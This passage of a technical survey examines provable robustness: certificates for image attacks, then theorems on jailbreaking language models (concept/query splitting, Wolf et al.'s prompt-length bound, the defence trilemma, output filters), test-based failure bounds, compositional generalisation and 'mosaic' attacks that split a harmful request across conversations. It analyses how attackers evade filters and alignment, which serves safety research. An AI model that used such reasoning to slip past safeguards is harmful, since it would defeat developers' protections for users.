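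As a check on LPIPS distance, people looked at 2,800 pairs of images and said whether the two were the same. The correlation between LPIPS distance and the share of people who saw a difference was 0.94. This correlation is between averages for seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, so it shows that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack well. But an attacker needs only one image that looks unchanged to people despite a large LPIPS distance, and a correlation between averages can't rule that out.

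Training against the LPIPS set helped with unfamiliar attacks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the resulting classifier was right on 32.5% of images when an attacker could choose the best of five attacks, none of them used in its training. The best classifier trained on just one of the five reached 12.3%. But an attack designed for the LPIPS set reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. These accuracies are not certificates, because training only approximates the search for the worst image in the set. The set also leaves out visible changes that preserve the meaning, such as a sticker on a road sign.

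### Regions shaped by neighbouring images

Work in 2026 continues to replace fixed lists of changes with variation taken from data. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification (2026)* smooths a classifier of radar images over artificially generated views of the same object. This made the classifier more accurate with and without attacks, but the reported gains under attack are for particular attacks, and a stronger one could reduce them.

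In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) certify predictions by adding noise to each image, mainly in the directions in which the 500 most similar training images differ. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is long in those directions. They tested the method on 100 photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether the person was smiling. At a noise level of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise in every direction.

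This does not replace the 70% that Li and colleagues reported for brightness, because the task and the certified region are both different. The equal noise level is also a poor basis for comparison, because the new method multiplies it by the spread among neighbouring images. An image counts as certified however small its radius is. With 100 noisy copies per image, the radius in any direction is at most 0.75 times the neighbours' spread in that direction. Measured in units of that spread, the neighbours themselves are typically about 22 units away, because their differences add up across about 500 directions.

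The certificate also assumes that the defender keeps using the neighbours of the original x after the attacker has altered it. A deployed classifier would look up the neighbours of the image it receives, and the theorem does not cover its answer in that case. Even with the original neighbours, the certified region extends only in the directions in which they differ, so changing a single pixel by one step would almost always take an image out of it.

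## What has been proved about adversarial prompts to language models?

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a language model. Unlike an image, it has no settings, such as angle or brightness, that defenders can list as things an attacker might change, and any change to it is visible. The attacker also has a different aim, which is to get an answer that the developers trained the model not to give, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Most theorems about jailbreaks describe the limits of defences, and each depends on assumptions that some defences can avoid.

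### Concepts and queries

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split every prompt into a concept and a query. The concept is what the prompt is about, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and the query is the wording around it, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker may change the query but not the concept. In robust PAC learning terms, a prompt's perturbation set contains all prompts with the same concept.

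A language model gives each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. Su and colleagues suppose that every prompt also has a true distribution, which the model learns to imitate. They assume that a prompt's concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that its query only affects how likely they are. If a new wording makes new answers possible, they count part of that wording as concept. This makes the assumption hard to refute, but leaves it unclear which part of a real prompt is the query.

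A concept is harmful if, for every query, the true distribution assigns harmful answers a total probability of at least 1 − η, where η is small.

### Imitating the training corpus

The first theorem applies a PAC-Bayes bound to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge corpus of text. Here P is the distribution of prompts behind the corpus, and a share α of them have harmful concepts. The loss on a prompt is the total variation distance between the model's answers and the true distribution. It is 0 for perfect imitation and can't exceed 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, models drawn from ρ satisfy

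average loss on P ≤ training loss + gap,

average loss on harmful prompts ≤ (training loss + gap) / α.

The gap is the usual square-root term, about √(KL(ρ‖π)/2n). The factor 1/α covers the case where all of the loss falls on the harmful prompts. It is also a density ratio, because conditioning P on harmful prompts makes each of them 1/α times as likely.

A low loss on these prompts is bad for a defender. If η is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.3, the model gives harmful answers at least 60% of the time on average. Su and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model will reproduce the harmful material in its corpus unless further training prevents it.

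The bound on the loss on harmful prompts weakens as α shrinks. Suppose the training loss and the gap add up to 0.03. If α is 0.1, the loss on harmful prompts is at most 0.3, but if α is 0.01, the limit is 3, which is vacuous. The theorem is informative only when the training loss and the gap add up to less than α.

For a rough value of α, Su and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 2, who labelled about 0.2% of their training documents as harmful. 1/α is then 500, and multiplying 0.03 by it gives 15. Su and colleagues consider 0.2% far too low, because the developers scored documents line by line and a harmful text can consist largely of harmless lines.

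Even with zero training loss, the gap can make the bound for harmful prompts vacuous when α is 0.2%. Su and colleagues estimate that the KL term is about equal to the number of parameters and that a corpus contains more than 10 billion distinct prompts. With n = 10 billion and a billion parameters, the gap is 0.22, so α would have to exceed 22% for the bound to be non-vacuous. With a million parameters, the gap is 0.007, and dividing it by α = 0.002 gives 3.5. At these sizes, the bound is therefore non-vacuous for the average prompt, as Su and colleagues maintain, but not for harmful prompts. With 100 billion parameters and the same n, the gap exceeds 2 before it is divided by α, so the bound is vacuous even for the average prompt.

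Rare harmful material may still be unsafe to train on, because a model may imitate it closely even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The training loss also can't be calculated, since nobody knows the true distribution of answers.

The bound covers prompts drawn from P, which Su and colleagues call direct prompts. An attacker can write prompts that P would never produce, and the theorem does not limit the loss on them. Su and colleagues assume that the model still gives meaningful answers to such prompts.

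### A lower bound after alignment

After pretraining, developers usually align a model by training it further to prefer safe and helpful answers. In the framework, alignment replaces ρ with a new distribution γ over models. The second theorem gives a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success against a model drawn from γ.

Take one harmful concept and list the n answers that a model might give. Each model then corresponds to a list of n probabilities. A jailbreak succeeds if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least some small threshold p, because the attacker can then expect to see one within about 1/p attempts. Su and colleagues also assume that an attacker can shift the probabilities by a distance of up to ε by changing the query. A model is therefore out of reach only if its harmful answers are sufficiently unlikely under the direct prompt. The attacker succeeds with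 probability at least

1 − γ_s · (1 − Φ(a_ε)).

The factor 1 − Φ(a_ε) approximates the share of all possible lists that are out of reach, and γ_s is the highest density of γ among those lists, relative to a uniform distribution. The quantity a_ε grows with ε and with the number of harmful answers.

For example, suppose 10 of 100 possible answers are harmful, and an attacker can jailbreak any model that gives those 10 a total probability of at least 1%. If a model's list of 100 probabilities is picked uniformly at random, the harmful answers total 10% on average, and only about one list in 14 million gives them less than 1%. (The normal approximation gives an even smaller share, because it is inaccurate for so few answers.) If alignment makes none of those rare lists more than a million times as likely as under the uniform distribution, an attacker can jailbreak at least 93% of aligned models.

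But alignment does not produce lists at random. If it always brought the harmful answers below 1%, γ_s would be at least 14 million and the lower bound would be zero or negative. So the theorem does not rule out a defence that concentrates models deep in the safe zone, which is what developers are trying to do. Su and colleagues argue that this zone is tiny in practice because harmful answers can take so many forms, but they don't prove that alignment can't reach it.

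The theorem also assumes the attacker's power ε instead of deriving it, so it does not show that any change to a query would move a real model's answers that far. The probability is over models drawn from γ, whereas a company releases a single model.

### Do harmful answers remain possible?

The second theorem depends above all on the assumption that alignment leaves harmful answers within the model's range, so that they keep some probability. There is a good argument for this in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common alignment method. RLHF rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The best solution is

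new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/b),

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible in the reference model remains possible. Suppose a harmful answer and a refusal start out equally likely, the refusal earns 1 more in reward, and b is 0.1. The probability of the harmful answer then falls from one half to about 1 in 22,000.

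Su and colleagues propose a change to training that could remove some harmful answers. When a prompt is harmful, they use the reference model's probabilities for a safer version of the prompt. Any answer that the reference model never gives to the safer version then gets probability zero. A network usually gives every possible answer some probability unless the developer cuts off unlikely words during generation, so the change mostly makes harmful answers rarer. In tests with eleven kinds of prompt, the average success rate of attacks fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. A helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

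### What separate filters change

A filter outside the model can block answers that the model can still give. If the filter recognised every harmful answer, which is difficult, none would reach the user, and the assumption about range would fail for the system as a whole.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that some harm always gets through if alignment leaves harmful answers possible and the filter can make only q calls to the model. The argument also requires that the filter release one of the model's answers. If each answer is harmful with probability h, all q are harmful with probability h^q, and even a perfect filter must then release a harmful one. For h = 1% and q = 4, that happens once in 100 million times. A filter that may refuse to answer is not subject to this limit.

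In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, filters did much worse than this. When a filter could choose among up to 64 answers instead of taking the first, the share of harmful outputs fell from 24% to 9% for a model with 120 billion parameters, and from 42% to 26% for one with 3 billion. Most of the improvement came with the first 16 answers. If each prompt had the same 24% chance of a harmful answer, a perfect filter with 64 answers would almost never fail. The remaining harm must therefore come from prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, from errors by the filter, or from errors in the labels, which were based on keywords. Dutt and colleagues state that they have not shown alignment to be impossible.

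*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no prompt filter much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. The result may not apply to a filter that is as powerful as the model or has access to its internals. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no robust guardrail can enforce a policy on prompts. Such a policy requires the guardrail to process every acceptable prompt and block every forbidden one, so a defender willing to block some acceptable prompts has an easier task.

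Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, defend a model by training classifiers to distinguish its safe internal states from unsafe ones, and adjusting the state during generation whenever it crosses the learned boundary. Control theory gives conditions under which the state stays on the safe side. But the classifiers learn the boundary from labelled examples, so the guarantee holds only if that boundary captures what the developers mean by safe. An attacker would look for harmful answers that the classifiers classify as safe. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences on six models and traced the defences' failures to assumptions that the test prompts did not satisfy.

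### Behaviours that keep some probability

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) reach a stronger conclusion than Su and colleagues by assuming more about the model. They treat its output as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − w. Alignment makes w small. A prompt updates the weights by Bayes' rule, raising the weight of the component under which that prompt was more likely.

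Suppose that text from the bad component favours it by a factor of at least e^β per sentence on average, however long the text already is. Then for any w above zero there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β,

where ε is the remaining difference in a behaviour score that runs from −1 to 1. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/w) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/w) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, three sentences are enough, although w is only about 1 in 500 million. Making w another million times smaller adds fewer than two sentences.

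Some common defences only increase the prompt length. Drawing many answers and returning the best-behaved one adds the logarithm of the number of answers to the sum, so 1,000 answers add less than one sentence in this example. Fixed instructions at the start of every conversation increase the prompt length roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. Alignment may also make β larger. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was one-fifth as large in a model without alignment, but they present this effect only as a conjecture. Their experiments used specially trained models in place of the two components, because nobody knows how to extract the real ones.

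Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, also reports that weakening bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety. But the theorem also requires the bad component to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. A model that wrote each sentence independently of everything before it would be useless, but it shows why positive probability alone is not enough. If each sentence had a 1% chance of being harmful, no prompt could raise that chance.

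A defence can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by removing the bad component (w = 0) or by making it hard to distinguish from the rest. It can also intervene while the model is running, since the theorem assumes a fixed model. Capping prompt length can avoid the conclusion too, but it doesn't prove the model is safe, because the formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and a shorter prompt might also work.

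### The defence trilemma

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no such rewriting rule can have all of the following properties:

- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Preserved usefulness.** Safe prompts stay as they are.
- **Completeness.** After rewriting, the model's response to every prompt is safe.

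A response counts as safe if its harm score is below a threshold τ. The score must vary continuously with the prompt, some prompts must be safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts must be connected (all in one piece). The proof has passed the proof checker Lean.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's harm score equals the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The rule leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The harm score there is 0.5, which is not below the threshold.

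This failure is very small, because a rule that sends every x above 0.5 to 1 − x is continuous, preserves usefulness and makes every prompt safe except 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a response at the threshold may be harmless if the defender sets τ low enough. They also prove that a whole region stays unsafe if the harm score rises steeply enough at the boundary. The condition is G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is the slope of the score at the boundary, K is the largest factor by which the rule can stretch distances between prompts, and ℓ is the most that the score changes per unit of distance that the rule moves a prompt. In the example on the line, G, K and ℓ are all 1, so the condition fails.

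Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of 82 types of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They chose a smooth rule that moved prompts almost along lines of equal harm. The theorem predicted that three types would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. A rule that could jump up to eight steps across the map left none unsafe. Allowing jumps is one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem assumes continuity.

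Real prompts are strings of discrete symbols, so one cannot change gradually into another. Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a theorem for finite sets, which shows that a complete rule that preserves usefulness must give two different prompts the same rewrite. This hardly hinders safety, because a defender can replace a harmful prompt with a harmless one, giving both the same rewrite, and keep a copy of the original. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the trilemma does not cover refusing prompts, checking answers or retraining the model.

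### What a clean test proves

Testing can bound a finished system's failure rate without a theory of how the system works. Suppose its failure rate on some distribution of prompts is r. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n, which drops to 5% when r is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. So if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests that is 0.3%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9%. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about three million tests without a failure.

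As with any held-out test set, the prompts must be drawn independently from the distribution in question, and the developers must not have fitted the system to them.

The choice of distribution matters as much as the number of tests. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts contain harmful concepts, and 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no failures. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.03%, but the failure rate on harmful prompts could be as high as 3%, which is larger by the same factor 1/α as before, here 100. If 10,000 harmful prompts were tested directly and produced no failures, the limit would be 0.03%, but only for harmful prompts drawn in the same way.

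An attacker can draw prompts from a different distribution than the test set's, or find one prompt that makes the model fail and keep sending it. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, the attacker may not need a prompt outside the test set. If a test prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, a single trial will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting that answer at least once.

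## Can any bound cover new combinations of familiar parts?

An attacker can leave the training distribution just by combining familiar words and topics in new ways. Suppose a request has six slots, such as topic, format and tone, each with 50 options. There are then 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, possible requests. A billion distinct training examples cover only 6.4% of them, even though each option may appear 20 million times.

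*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines compositional generalisation as generalisation to test data that shares no combination of the relevant parts with the training data. A picture of a small blue cube is a valid test only if the training pictures never show one, though they may show small things, cubes and blue things. For such a shift, the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite, so bounds that depend on either are vacuous.

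Without an assumption about structure, a low average error on the billion examples gives no information about the error on the other 14.6 billion requests. As in the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, two labelling rules can agree on every training request and disagree on all the others. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict how an environment responds to actions, which can agree on all the training data and disagree on new combinations.

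### Parts that add up

One useful assumption is that each part makes its own separate contribution. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, where the training set lacks waterbirds on land. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability, given its attributes, is the sum of a term for the bird and a term for the background, apart from a constant. The missing combination then follows from the other three:

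(waterbird, land) = (waterbird, water) − (landbird, water) + (landbird, land).

In general, if a model of this form is exactly right about the training combinations, it is also right about any valid combination that is a weighted sum of them with weights adding up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this assumption alone gives no guarantee for any other combination.

With six slots of 50 options each, 295 well-chosen combinations are enough to calculate the scores of all 15.6 billion. These are one base combination and the 6 × 49 combinations that differ from it in a single slot. The score of any combination is then the sum of its six single-change scores minus five times the base score. If combinations are drawn at random, about 20,000 are enough at 95% confidence according to the theorem of Mahajan and colleagues, provided that 50 options per slot are enough for the theorem to apply.

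Errors also add up, because the formula for a new combination adds six scores and subtracts five. If each of the 295 scores is off by up to 0.01, the new combination's score can be off by 0.11. The theorem assumes no error on the training combinations. It also assumes that each combination produces the same kinds of image as in training, and that the defender knows how often each combination will occur. An attacker can break the last two assumptions by picking odd images and choosing the frequencies.

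In experiments, Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from the training data. For the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst combination averaged 78.7% with their method, compared with 43.0% for ordinary training. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 58.7% and 7.5%. Despite these large improvements, an attacker who chose the worst combination would still cause errors on about 21% of the bird photographs and 41% of the sentence pairs.

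*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves a similar result for interventions on a system. The effect of an unseen intervention is predictable if the intervention is a linear combination of observed ones and their effects combine in the same way. Without that linearity, a model can identify the effect of every observed intervention but not the effect of a new one.

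### Rules with several steps

Many rules do not add up in this way, because the effect of one part depends on another. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition for rules that work in steps. In Li's smallest example there are three inputs, each 0 or 1. Step one outputs z = 1 if the first two inputs differ and z = 0 otherwise. Step two compares z with the third input in the same way. The training data contain every input except 100 and 110. A network that is right on all the training data also gets these two right if it meets three conditions:

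1. It computes the answer in the same two steps.
2. Its internal value after step one distinguishes z = 0 from z = 1.
3. It uses only two internal values there, one for each z.

The number of internal values matters because the training data contain 101 but not 100. If the network gave the opening pair 1, 0 an internal value of its own, step two would never have been trained on that value with a final 0. But if the network uses the same value for 1, 0 and 0, 1, step two has already learned what to do from the training example 010. In 25 training runs, a network designed to meet all three conditions always got both new inputs right. Networks that violated any one condition always got both wrong.

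Li's theorem, verified in the proof checker Lean, applies to every new combination rather than to an average over them, so it would still hold if an attacker chose the combination. It also requires far fewer examples than there are combinations. If a rule processes the six slots one after another and has at most 50 possible intermediate results, it has five steps with 2,500 possible inputs each. The training data then have to include 12,500 step inputs instead of 15.6 billion requests.

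However, the defender has to know the steps in advance, and Li calls such structural knowledge the central bottleneck. The conditions also compare the network with a computation that is correct on the test data, so the defender cannot verify them from training data alone. Li proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, but the necessity result is weaker than it sounds. Its proof assumes that no model can provably generalise to step inputs it has never seen, and then takes the successful model's own computation as the correct one.

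Training on the intermediate steps is one way to encourage this structure. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on made-up facts that linked 2,000 entities through 200 relations. Models that learned to write out the intermediate entity handled new pairs of relations almost perfectly, while models trained only on final answers failed.

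Their bound on the error depends on KL(Q‖P), which is infinite if the test distribution includes a pattern of steps that never occurs in training. A second version has separate terms for the steps and for the answer given the steps. It is finite only if what the model learned about single steps carries over to new questions, which is again an assumption about structure. Both versions also divide the divergence by the number of training examples. This cannot be right, because a divergence of 1 nat can raise a fixed model's error from 1% to 36% however many examples it was trained on, as shown in the earlier table for KL budgets.

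### Bounds with a term for the shift

Other bounds leave the structure open and add a term for how far the test combinations are from the training data. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization*, create extra training sentences by swapping matching fragments between existing ones. They bound the error on new combinations by

training loss + complexity term + sampling term + L · W,

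where W is the Wasserstein distance between the enlarged training data and the test data, and L limits how fast the loss can change. On one hard test of turning commands into actions, their method raised accuracy from 8.9% to 67.4%.

An attacker controls the last term of the bound. Suppose the training requests are spread evenly over the six-slot combinations, and distance is the number of slots in which two requests differ. If the attacker repeats a single request, W is 5.88, the average number of slots in which a training request differs from it. The bound is then vacuous if changing one slot can change the loss by more than 0.17.

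The training loss in this bound is more useful against an attacker than the distance term. It uses the worst loss over all permitted swaps for each training example, so the swaps play the same role as a perturbation set in robust PAC learning. If the attacker can only make those swaps in inputs drawn from P, the bound holds without the distance term. This requires that every swap changes the correct output in the expected way and that the learner finds the worst swap, which training does only approximately.

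Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, separate a shift in single parts from a shift in their combinations. If the loss lies between 0 and M, they show that for any slot i the average loss changes by at most

M · (A + B + C).

A is the L1 distance between the training and test frequencies of the options in slot i. B is the average L1 distance between the distributions of the other slots, given the option in slot i. C measures how much the situations and correct actions change for a given instruction.

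Suppose an attacker uses every option as often as in training, but only in unseen combinations. Then A is zero. For any option in slot i, the other slots only take combinations of values that never appeared with that option in training, so B is 2, the largest possible L1 distance. The bound is at least 2M. The loss lies between 0 and M, so it can't change by more than M, and the bound is vacuous. If a cap on traffic limits such requests to 10% and nothing else changes, the bound is 0.2M, which is informative but twice the limit that total variation gives.

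Wang and colleagues prove a bound without B for a modular controller, which receives only the instruction for the current step. The bound still contains a term for new situations, which earlier steps can create. A modular controller may also lack information it needs. In one task, a robot had to put two objects into different containers. While placing the first object, the modular controller did not have the second instruction, so no amount of training could teach it to avoid the container that instruction named.

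Wang and colleagues also found that training data need not contain every combination. In a task with four objects, four containers and four buttons, they trained a robot on 16 of the 64 combinations, chosen so that every pair of options appeared once. The robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 combinations, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. The 78.2% is an average, and an attacker would pick the combinations on which the robot fails most often.

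### A conditional bound

If we know how the parts combine, we can derive a bound for every combination. Let an input have parts x₁ to x_m, and let the correct output be g(f₁(x₁), …, f_m(x_m)). Suppose the model computes each part separately, as h₁(x₁) to h_m(x_m), and combines the results with the same g. Suppose also that g is Lipschitz, with constant L_i for its i-th argument. Replacing the correct values with the model's values one at a time gives

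total error ≤ L₁ · |h₁(x₁) − f₁(x₁)| + … + L_m · |h_m(x_m) − f_m(x_m)|.

This holds for each input, whether or not its combination occurred in training. Averaging both sides over Q shows that the average total error depends only on how often Q uses each option, not on which options occur together. Average errors measured on P are therefore enough for a natural shift that changes only the combinations.

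A small average error on each part does not guarantee a small total error when an attacker chooses the combination. Suppose there are six parts with weights of 1, and in each slot the model's value is off by 0.5 for one option and exact for the other 49. If all options are equally common under P, the average error per part is 0.01 and the average total error is at most 0.06. An attacker who picks the bad option in every slot can raise the total error to 3, 50 times as much. Random testing would almost certainly miss that combination, because it comes up once in 15.6 billion draws from P.

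There are only 300 options, so the defender can find the bad ones by checking each option instead of whole requests. If the error is at most 0.01 for every option, the total error is at most 0.06 for any of the 15.6 billion combinations the attacker could choose. If an option has many versions, such as different wordings, the 0.01 limit has to hold for the worst version.

The error also depends on how the parts combine. If g gives a yes-or-no answer, it has no Lipschitz constant, but the model can be wrong only if it misreads at least one part. With six parts and an average error of 1% on each, the model's average error is therefore at most 6%. An attacker who knows one misread option may still be able to raise the error to 100%. Errors can also grow when each part's output feeds into the next. If each of six steps doubles the error it receives and adds 0.01, the final error can reach 0.63.

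In practice, the model also has to learn g, and the assumed structure may be slightly wrong. Let e_i be the worst error on part i and e_g the worst error of the learned combining rule. Let b be the largest difference between the correct output and what the assumed structure would give. The bound becomes

total error ≤ L₁e₁ + … + L_m e_m + e_g + b.

### Requests split across several inputs

An attacker can also spread a combination over several requests. Suppose a harmful task requires two pieces of information, each with many innocent uses. A filter that judges one request at a time must either refuse one of the pieces to everybody or release both. If it releases both, an attacker can collect them in separate conversations, even if no single answer is harmful by itself.

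Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call such attacks mosaic prompts. They point out that a filter on single outputs can ensure only that each output is acceptable, because it has no access to the other conversations or to the user's plan for combining the results. They add that the attack is limited because the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. If the pieces are as small as single letters, only someone who already knows the answer can assemble them.

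A bound on the error per input therefore cannot cover split requests, however small the error is. The guarantee has to cover the whole sequence. Some of the earlier online bounds hold for any sequence, but they add up mistakes on single inputs, so two answers that are harmful only in combination count as zero harm. Testing whole sequences brings back the counting problem, because 15.6 billion requests form about 2.4 × 10²⁰ ordered pairs.

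Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, prove a guarantee for sequences. They measure how far a set of answers raises an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer. If the confidence rises from p to p′, the leak is p′ ln(p′/p), so a rise from 10% to 90% leaks about 2 nats. If each reply leaks at most ε on average, k replies together leak at most

kε + dependence terms,

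where the dependence terms measure how strongly the replies are related to one another.

These dependence terms can account for the entire attack. For example, suppose a secret digit is the last digit of the sum of two other digits, each random by itself. Either digit alone leaks nothing, so ε is zero, but the two together reveal the secret. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the defender can limit the dependence terms as well as ε. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of questions, but an attacker can choose each question after reading the previous answer.

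Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. If a single answer could leak up to 2 nats, and the defender wants 20 answers to leak at most 0.1 nats in total, the limit per answer, ε, has to be 0.005 even without dependence terms, so t is 1 in 400. Honest users would get answers just as rarely. Glukhov and colleagues prove that other defences with the same guarantee also limit what honest users can learn, especially about questions close to the forbidden ones.

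### The form of the missing theorem

A theorem for compositional attacks would have to cover whole sequences of requests, with a single request as the simplest case. If the defender's system estimates the harm that its answers could do together, the theorem could state that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, this estimate is off by at most L₁e₁ + … + L_m e_m + e_g + b for every sequence of up to T requests that an attacker can build from the listed parts. This must hold even if the attacker chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. The system could then keep the harm below a set limit by stopping before its estimate comes within that margin of the limit. The theorem would also have to bound how often the system refuses ordinary requests.

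A theorem that covers new combinations of familiar parts would need four assumptions. First, every attack must split into parts from a known list, and the system must be able to find the split. Second, the harm must follow from the parts by a rule of known form, with an error of at most b. Third, the training data must determine the parts and the rule, as in the results of Mahajan and colleagues and of Li. Fourth, the defender must know which requests belong together, which is difficult if an attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models.

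| What the theorem needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| A worst-case error for each part | Exhaustive checks for short lists, certificates for some image changes, and robust PAC bounds for known perturbation sets |
| An accurate combining rule on unseen combinations | Proofs for additive models and for rules with known steps, if the model is exactly right on the training data |
| A small b | No proof for natural language |
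| A limit for whole sequences | A bound on leaks for fixed questions, with dependence terms |

Proving each row separately would not be enough, because the errors can interact. *PatchGen* (2026), for instance, has one guarantee for image classifiers when the images change and another when new classes appear. Both guarantees can hold at once, but the paper states that they do not control interactions between the two shifts.

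For semantic attacks, the parts are an input's meaning and form, and the correct answer depends only on the meaning. The theorem would have to show that the model recovers the meaning with small error from every form the attacker can use. The brightness certificates come close to showing this for one setting. For prompts, the concept and query framework assumes that meaning and wording can be separated, but nobody has a procedure that provably separates them in every paraphrase.

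Testing cannot replace the assumption about b. If a million random requests from the six-slot example all follow the assumed rule, the share of exceptions is at most 3 in a million with 95% confidence. An attacker needs only one exception, and this limit still allows about 47,000 among the 15.6 billion possible requests.
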